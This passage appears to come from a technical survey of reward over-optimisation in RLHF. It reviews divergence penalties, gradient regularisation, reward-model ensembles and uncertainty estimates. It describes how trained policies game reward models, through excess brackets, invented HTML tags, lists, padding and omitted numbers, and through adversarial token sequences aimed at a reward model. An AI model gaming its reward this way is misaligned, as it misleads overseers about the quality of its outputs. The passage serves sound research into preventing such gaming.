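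The reassuring result relies on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. They add that weaker assumptions that look sufficient often are not. In the three-answer example, errors never exceed 0.6, so they have no heavy tail, but the worst answer has the largest error and true reward still falls. Light tails rule out unlimited proxy reward at negligible divergence, but not ordinary over-optimisation.

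#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

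The harmful answers in the example above have a probability of one in 100 million, so 16,000 random samples would almost certainly miss them. The researchers therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence reached only 2.24, and Llama would almost never write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

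These results suggest that the two models had light-tailed errors, though the tests measured scores, not errors. The true reward and the error could both be heavy-tailed and still produce a light-tailed score if they cancelled out, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited text length can't have heavy-tailed rewards, because it can produce only finitely many texts. The practical question is whether some reachable texts score high enough to have the same effect as heavy tails.

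### Why chi-squared divergence gives stronger guarantees

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's answers, while chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. In the heavy-tailed example, the favoured answers become 100,000 times as likely and reach a total probability of 0.001. They contribute 0.001 × ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0115 to the KL divergence but 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

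Chi-squared divergence limits how far any average can move. If some quantity has standard deviation s under the reference policy, then

change in its average ≤ s · √χ².

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and requires only that s is finite. It limits how much the policy can gain from a reward model's error. KL divergence gives no such limit when the error is heavy-tailed, even if its variance is finite. If Pr(X > t) were 1/t³, the standard deviation would be 0.87, and raising the average error by 20 would require a χ² of at least 530, but the KL divergence could be arbitrarily small. With 1/t², the variance is infinite, so the χ² guarantee fails too.

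The bound Tang and colleagues derived for reward errors contains the same divergence, since their coverage coefficient is √(1 + χ²). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar bound into a training method by penalising the divergence. This is a form of pessimism, because the penalty grows with the possible error in the reward.

#### Penalising chi-squared divergence in DPO

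The χPO method makes one change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to penalising KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. The KL term stays because chi-squared divergence alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the rearrangement behind DPO then fails.

Adding the extra term to the KL penalty reduces how strongly the optimal policy can favour high-scoring answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the KL penalty alone allows an answer's probability to grow by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. With the mixed penalty, the limit is of the order of 1 + 1/λ, or about 11.

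In an example of this effect adapted from Huang and colleagues, one prompt has four possible answers, and developers collect 100 comparisons of answers from the reference policy.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | 0.490 | 0 | 0 |

About 13% of such datasets contain neither the excellent answer nor the bad one. If the only two candidate reward functions differ in which of these answers they score as the good one, these datasets can't be used to determine which function is correct, and the learned reward may score the bad answer above the excellent one. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.26.

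| λ | Bad answer, KL penalty | True reward, KL penalty | Bad answer, mixed penalty | True reward, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 59.6% | 0.20 | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 0.42 | 1.7% | 0.39 |

The mixed penalty is stronger than the KL penalty at the same λ, so a fair comparison uses the best λ for each. The KL penalty still reaches only 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the mixed penalty. A KL penalty strong enough to hold down the bad answer also keeps the policy giving the useless one. Huang and colleagues show that, in this construction, the KL penalty's shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly than the mixed penalty's as the dataset grows, even with the best λ.

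Huang and colleagues' general theorem limits how far the trained policy can fall short of any other policy. With n preference comparisons and a suitable λ, the shortfall is at most proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is the other policy's divergence from the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues had proved a similar guarantee for pessimism with linear rewards, and this theorem extends it to more general policies. However, the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and choosing the best λ requires knowing quantities that developers can't observe. The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry formula, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

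They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far more forgiving of a weak penalty or long training. Its best result was barely above DPO's, by less than the standard error, and at λ = 0.05 its win rate also fell with four passes. The method therefore made over-optimisation slower and milder in this test without eliminating it.

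#### A lower bound on true reward

*Correlated Proxies* uses chi-squared divergence to show when optimising a proxy must improve the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²) / ρ.

This follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations, the first part contributes ρ times the true gain. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so it can contribute at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

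In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.59. At λ = 0.4 the formula guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.015, and it actually rises by 0.019. At λ = 0.1 the formula guarantees only that true reward falls by no more than 0.22, and it actually falls by 0.19. A positive bound proves that the policy has improved, but the policy may have improved or worsened if the bound is negative.

The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple for a better proxy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bound will be positive for any policy, and developers have to estimate ρ without observing the true reward. The bound is of little use far from the reference policy, because χ² is at least e^K − 1 at a KL divergence of K. At 10 nats, √χ² is at least 148. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy reward would then have to rise by at least 21 standard deviations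 before the bound became positive.

In an RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best λ for each penalty.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. Chi-squared outperformed KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

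The choice of what to penalise matters more in tasks with many steps. RLHF normally penalises changes in the policy's choice of action at each step. *Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but over many steps small changes in behaviour can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time let blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in actions, with either KL or chi-squared divergence, did not improve on the reference policy's true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Penalising changes in occupancy gave true rewards of −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. The same distinction could matter for language models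 that act over many turns or use tools.

### Rényi divergence

Chi-squared divergence belongs to a wider family. The Rényi divergence of order q, for q above 1, is

D_q = log(average over the reference policy of (π/π_ref)^q) / (q − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order q becomes KL divergence as q approaches 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at q = 2. Higher orders give more weight to the answers whose probability has grown most.

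Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting the Rényi divergence D_q also limits the gain in proxy reward for some heavy-tailed rewards. They assume that the probability of a reward differing from its average by more than t is at most 2·exp(−(t/c)^k), for some positive c and k. Normal distributions satisfy this with k = 2, and values of k below 1 allow heavy tails. The gain is at most A·(D_q + B)^(1/k) + C, where A, B and C are constants.

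This bound rules out unlimited proxy reward at a fixed divergence, which a limit on KL divergence can't do when k is below 1. It doesn't cover power laws such as 1/t², which have even heavier tails. It limits only the proxy reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still give worse answers. Because of its constants, the bound also doesn't shrink to zero as the divergence does.

Best-of-n sampling meets a similar limit automatically. It makes no answer more than n times as likely as the starting policy does, so its Rényi divergence of every order is at most log n. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, under the same assumption about tails, it avoids severe forms of catastrophic Goodhart.

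One experiment compared KL and Rényi penalties by using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model, with a stronger "gold" reward model measuring quality. Ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes extreme scores dominate. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off.

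They saw the same contrast when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with sequences of token numbers, which could be nonsensical as text. With a KL penalty, the score from the attacked model kept rising while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and stabilised.

These experiments fixed λ at 1 for every penalty. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders penalised any given policy at least as heavily as KL did. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the kind of penalty rather than its strength. A KL penalty with a larger λ would have been a useful control.

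### Looking for flatter optima

Ackermann and colleagues instead let the policy move far from its starting point but steer it away from narrow peaks in the reward. They reason that reward hacking often depends on a precise trick, such as unusual formatting that causes grading errors. True quality should change little between similar answers, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error.

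Gradient regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's parameters. A large gradient means that small changes in the policy would change the reward a lot. The algorithm estimates the effect of the penalty by calculating a second gradient at slightly altered parameters. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

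Sharp peaks in the learned reward provably imply errors in the reward model if the true reward changes smoothly and actions vary continuously. Text does not vary continuously, so the argument is only suggestive for language models. It also does not cover broad regions where the reward model is wrong. The gradient is small in such regions, so the gradient penalty could even steer the policy into them.

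A related technique, the reference reset, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. If training solved the penalised problem exactly each time, every round would multiply the probabilities by a factor of exp(reward/λ). After i rounds, the policy would match the result of one round with a penalty of λ/i, so resets would only weaken the penalty.

In practice, resets did more than that. On Reddit summaries judged by a gold reward model, they raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed λ did as well. The win rate also rose from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not benefit, with a win rate of 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

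Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to flatter optima. Between resets, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers fell together. This is a correlation, but it fits the results of penalising the gradient directly. The table shows win rates against reference answers for the instruction tasks, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for the maths tasks.

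| Task and grader | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
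| Maths, rule-based reward | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, rule-based reward | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. Its advantage over the KL penalty was largest with the language-model judge, which was easy to fool. On the instruction tasks, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the answers, so those results don't measure whether people would prefer the answers. All the models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

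### When developers drop the penalty

Developers increasingly train language models with rule-based rewards, which check an answer against a known solution. These checks are as reliable on unfamiliar answers as on familiar ones, which removes the main reason for staying near the reference policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

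The maths results support treating the two kinds of reward differently. With a rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With a language-model judge, training without a penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. The judge was given the correct solution, but in this kind of training policies learned to exploit it with excess brackets and invented HTML tags.

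Rule-based rewards can still distort what a policy learns. On a harder set of maths problems, training without a penalty raised accuracy on the most difficult fifth from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept rising slightly. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the most difficult fifth reached 16.2%.

Some researchers also leave out the explicit KL penalty when training against a learned reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) replaces it with an objective that allows for errors in the reward, and reports a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

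## Do ensembles of reward models prevent over-optimisation?

A reward ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one. It protects against errors that only some of the models make, because an answer that one model overrates usually gets ordinary scores from the others. In most experiments, ensembles have produced better policies than single reward models, and in some they eliminated over-optimisation. They do not prevent it in general, because reward models trained on the same comparisons share some errors, and a policy can still exploit those.

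### Combining several scores

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 5.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.70 |
| Bad, but all five overrate it | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.86 |

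The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the good answer, because one extreme score outweighs four low ones. The other three rules rank the good answer higher. But all four rules rank the answer that all five models overrate first. Subtracting more standard deviations would not help, because the scores for that answer are as close together as the scores for the good answer.

An ensemble can score an answer conservatively by taking the minimum of its models' scores, or their mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules are practical forms of pessimism, but they also lower the scores of excellent answers that the models disagree about.

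Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt, and different models can settle on different constants. Developers therefore have to give the scores a common baseline for each prompt before combining them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median and the minimum are otherwise meaningless. If one of two models adds ten points to every answer to a prompt, the minimum nearly always comes from the other model, and the ensemble is no safer than that model alone. Different constants also inflate the standard deviation, but they don't change how the mean ranks the answers.

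To solve this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the training loss, equal to 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. The penalty pulls the scores for each prompt towards an average of zero. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant, so they need no correction.

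### Ensembles trained on a gold model's labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues with ensembles. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained five proxies on all of these comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. In a second version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

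"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), all three beat the average single proxy. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. The mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance-penalised mean showed no over-optimisation with either kind of label.

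Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing the gold reward. With a single reward model, this required λ = 0.2, which substantially reduced the gold reward.

Disagreement among the proxies helps explain why the mean did worse. When PPO optimised the mean with noisy labels, the variance in the five proxies' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training, which suggests that the policy was finding answers that only some of them overrated. When the reward penalised this variance, the variance grew by only about 20%.

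Four proxies worked noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. Ensembles also helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, and with different amounts of training data. They therefore provide a benefit beyond that of larger reward models and more comparisons.

### Reward models that agree on test data and diverge under optimisation

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and varied the reward models' pretraining as well as their fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising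 Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully, and writing news summaries that are factually consistent with the article.

On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimisation exposed large differences between them. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks an average of 2.21 points higher than random summaries. The same picks gained 1.96 points when scored by models that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning seed, and only 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a reward model with different pretraining did the scoring.

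The reward models also ranked different answers highest. Given the same 64 summaries, two models with the same pretraining ranked the same one highest 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time. The models' rankings of the policy's answers became less alike over the course of reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

Preference comparisons determine how a reward model scores ordinary answers but not how it scores unusual ones, so its scores for unusual answers depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. Bai and colleagues had trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this experiment may have understated reward hacking because both models came from the same pretraining data.

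### How much the ensembles helped

The researchers grouped these models into ensembles of five, whose members either shared their pretraining (fine-tune ensembles) or were pretrained separately (pretrain ensembles). Each ensemble scored an answer by the mean of its members' scores. The table shows how often the best-of-n answer beat an answer from the starting policy, with n = 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons.

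| Task | Parameters per model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

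Pretrain ensembles did best in every row. On summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model. How the scores were combined mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. With the largest pretrain ensemble on summaries, the mean had a win rate of 90.0% and the minimum 88.3%. Conservative rules such as the minimum did slightly better than the mean only with smaller models.

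Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and the quality of its answers did fall. The next table shows the judge's average score for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, again combined by the mean.

| KL coefficient λ | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
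| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble's score held up under a weaker penalty. It still fell when the penalty became too weak, but by much less. With larger reward models, pretrain ensembles showed no such decline on this measure.

That judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's ratings showed more over-optimisation than the first judge's, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

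### Exploits that every member rewards

Even pretrain ensembles did not prevent some forms of reward hacking. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were lists, and the share was similar for policies trained against three of the ensemble's members individually.

Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Labellers had slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but the policy took both far beyond anything in the preference data. Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers, because a summary that asserts less has fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models rewarded this strategy, which probably explains why ensembles helped little on that task.

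Ensembles miss these exploits because their members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Earlier research cited by Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty well for borderline cases but understates it far from the training data.

Suppose three reward models add 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 points for each extra sentence. Ten extra sentences add 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 points. The models now disagree more, but their minimum score still rises by 2.0 points, and their mean minus one standard deviation rises by 2.1. Developers would have to subtract more than six standard deviations to stop padding from raising the score, and a penalty that severe would also suppress many good answers.

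### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation under best-of-n, and that a small KL penalty removes what remains under PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. The type of ensemble cannot explain the difference, because the pretrain ensembles that still allowed reward hacking were more diverse than those used by Coste and colleagues.

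A more likely reason is that the studies defined quality differently. In a gold-model experiment, a policy that writes only lists counts as successful if the gold model scores lists highly. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and inspected the answers, so they could notice a habit that all the reward models scored highly. Of their two judges, the one trained on the same comparisons as the reward models detected less over-optimisation, which supports this explanation.

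The label noise also differed. Reversing labels at random does not favour any particular feature, so the errors it causes should depend partly on the training run, and an ensemble can cancel some of them. Human labellers make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer responses, which every reward model trained on their labels can learn.

Finally, Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps, compared with 3,000 for most of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues, although a step may not represent the same amount of training in both studies. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each λ. They argue that tracking a policy during training can understate the reward achievable at a given KL divergence. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

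### What more members can and cannot fix

Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied ensembles that average the scores of m reward models drawn independently from the same training process. They proved that as m increases, the true reward of the optimal KL-penalised policy approaches what it would be if the policy were optimised for the average reward model that the process produces. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

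The proof has two steps. The average of m independent scores differs from its expected value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√m. The researchers then show that if two reward functions are close on the reference policy's answers, the policies optimised for them earn similar true rewards. The difference is at most

C · (standard deviation of true reward) · (root-mean-square difference between the two reward functions),

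where C depends on λ and on the size of the rewards.

If the training process is unbiased, so that its average reward model equals the true reward, a large ensemble is as good as the true reward. But any bias the models share remains, however large the ensemble. If the models' average scores matched the proxy in the earlier three-answer example, even a very large ensemble would lead to a policy that mostly gives the worst answer at λ = 0.1.

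This also suggests why pretraining seeds matter. As a fine-tune ensemble grows, it converges to the average over fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model, which still includes any errors from that model's pretraining. A pretrain ensemble also averages over those errors, but not over errors in the labels its members share.

The theorem covers the mean, not the conservative rules that worked best for Coste and colleagues. Its constant, C, is also far too large to help choose an ensemble size. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, C can be as large as 5 billion. Even if the true reward and the members' scores each had a standard deviation of only 0.1, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would take more than 10¹⁷ reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles.

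#### Counting independent opinions

A formula from survey statistics gives a more practical sense of the limit. If each of m reward models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

σ² · (1/m + (1 − 1/m) · ρ).

With five models, the variance falls to 0.2σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6σ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

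Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used this relationship to measure how many independent models an ensemble is worth. Four evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error that all the evaluators share.

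If the errors have light enough tails, best-of-n overstates the quality of its chosen answer for a prompt by at most √(2v log n) in expectation, not counting any constant error that applies to all answers. Here v is the variance of the average error. With σ = 1 and n = 12,500, the limit is 4.3 points for a single model, 1.9 for five independent models, and 3.5 for five models with a correlation of 0.56.

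Disagreement among an ensemble's members cannot reveal an error they all share. If every reward model gives a score of 2 to an answer that deserves 0, the scores are the same as if the answer deserved 2. Only outside evidence, such as a checkable answer, can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab ran a small test in which five evaluators chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school maths problems with checkable answers. The policy was weak, solving only about 3% of problems per attempt.

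| Rule | Correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

The mean of five evaluators beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the other rules for combining scores differed reliably from the mean. Ensembling helped a little, but using a more conservative rule made no clear difference.

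### Sharing one network between several heads

Running five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of running one, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less of both. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used a single network with three separate final layers, or heads, and took the lowest of the three scores. The reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

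Ordinary PPO over-optimised, but the three-headed model avoided much of the resulting decline in gold reward and reached a level similar to three separate reward models. It also needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three.

The heads share the same internal representation, so they are less likely to make different mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that Gleave and Irving had earlier found disagreement between such heads to be only weakly related to error on summarisation. They suggest that the method may work better on their own task, answering varied instructions.

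Each member can instead have its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to a shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights into one model, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. This can work only if the members share their pretraining, because averaging the weights of networks trained from scratch usually produces a poor network. The members of a pretrain ensemble therefore cannot be merged, although this type of ensemble performed best in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues varied their models in other ways, such as using different learning rates and starting from different checkpoints of the same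 supervised training run.

Using a simplified two-layer reward model, they show why averaging weights can do better than averaging scores. Suppose a training run learns to use some feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs gives that feature influence proportional to p. Averaging the weights gives it influence proportional to p², because averaging scales the feature by p in each layer. A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts 81 times as much as a quirk that 10% of runs learn, compared with nine times as much with score averaging.

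Experiments in which 25% of the labels were reversed are consistent with this account. The weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the reversed labels than the score-averaged one and was slightly more accurate on summaries from other policies.

In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same large language model labelled the training data and judged the summaries, so this result could not expose any bias in the labels. Averaging the weights of two models also worked better than a two-member score ensemble, but the researchers did not test larger score ensembles because they required too much computation. When measured by a separate, larger reward model, quality still eventually collapsed with weight averaging, but later than without it. Averaging ten models instead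 of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

Under the p² argument, weight averaging does not remove a bias that every run learns, because p is then close to 1. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports such a case, in which a weight-averaged reward model scored biased answers above unbiased ones and PPO amplified the bias. The bias grew faster than with two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking, which also failed.

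### Estimating uncertainty from a single model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced the ensemble with a measure of how unfamiliar an answer looks to one reward model. Let e be the vector that represents a prompt and answer just before the final layer. The uncertainty of the score is

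b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b is a constant and M adds up the products eeᵀ for all the answers in the training data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty is low in directions that the training data cover well. For instance, suppose 100 training vectors of length one point in one direction and a single one points at right angles to them. If the added multiple is 1, an answer in the rare direction is about seven times as uncertain as one in the common direction.

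This measure addresses a weakness of ensembles, because it assigns high uncertainty to an answer far from the training data even if every reward model in an ensemble would overrate it. It still fails if the network represents an exploit much like an ordinary good answer. The formula's derivation also assumes an infinitely wide network.

The researchers tested the measure on 7-billion-parameter reward models, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The uncertainty generally rose as PPO continued and the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. On summaries, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, and using five models did not help.

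They then used the measure in training. One version subtracts a penalty from each answer's score. Another, called AdvPO, finds the single set of plausible final-layer weights that gives the policy the lowest average reward relative to some reference answers, and trains the policy against it. This is less conservative than assuming the worst about every answer separately. The table shows wins and losses in comparisons judged by GPT-4 and people, with reward models trained on human preferences. The remaining comparisons were ties.

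| Comparison | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty against PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50.0% / 30.0% |
| Per-answer penalty against 3-model ensemble | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64.0% / 26.0% |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75.0% / 18.0% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55.0% / 39.0% |
| AdvPO against 3-model ensemble | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77.0% / 20.0% |
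| AdvPO against LoRA ensemble | 65.5% / 19.0% | 84.0% / 16.0% |

Much of AdvPO's advantage over PPO on summaries came from the reference answers, since its lead shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too. The ensemble in these comparisons had three models of 3 billion parameters each, roughly matching the single 7-billion-parameter model in total size. The results therefore favour one large reward model over several small ones of similar total size, but do not show that the measure would beat an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models.

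A reward model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that subtracting this estimate from the reward kept reinforcement learning stable for longer and gave the best final performance of the methods it compared.

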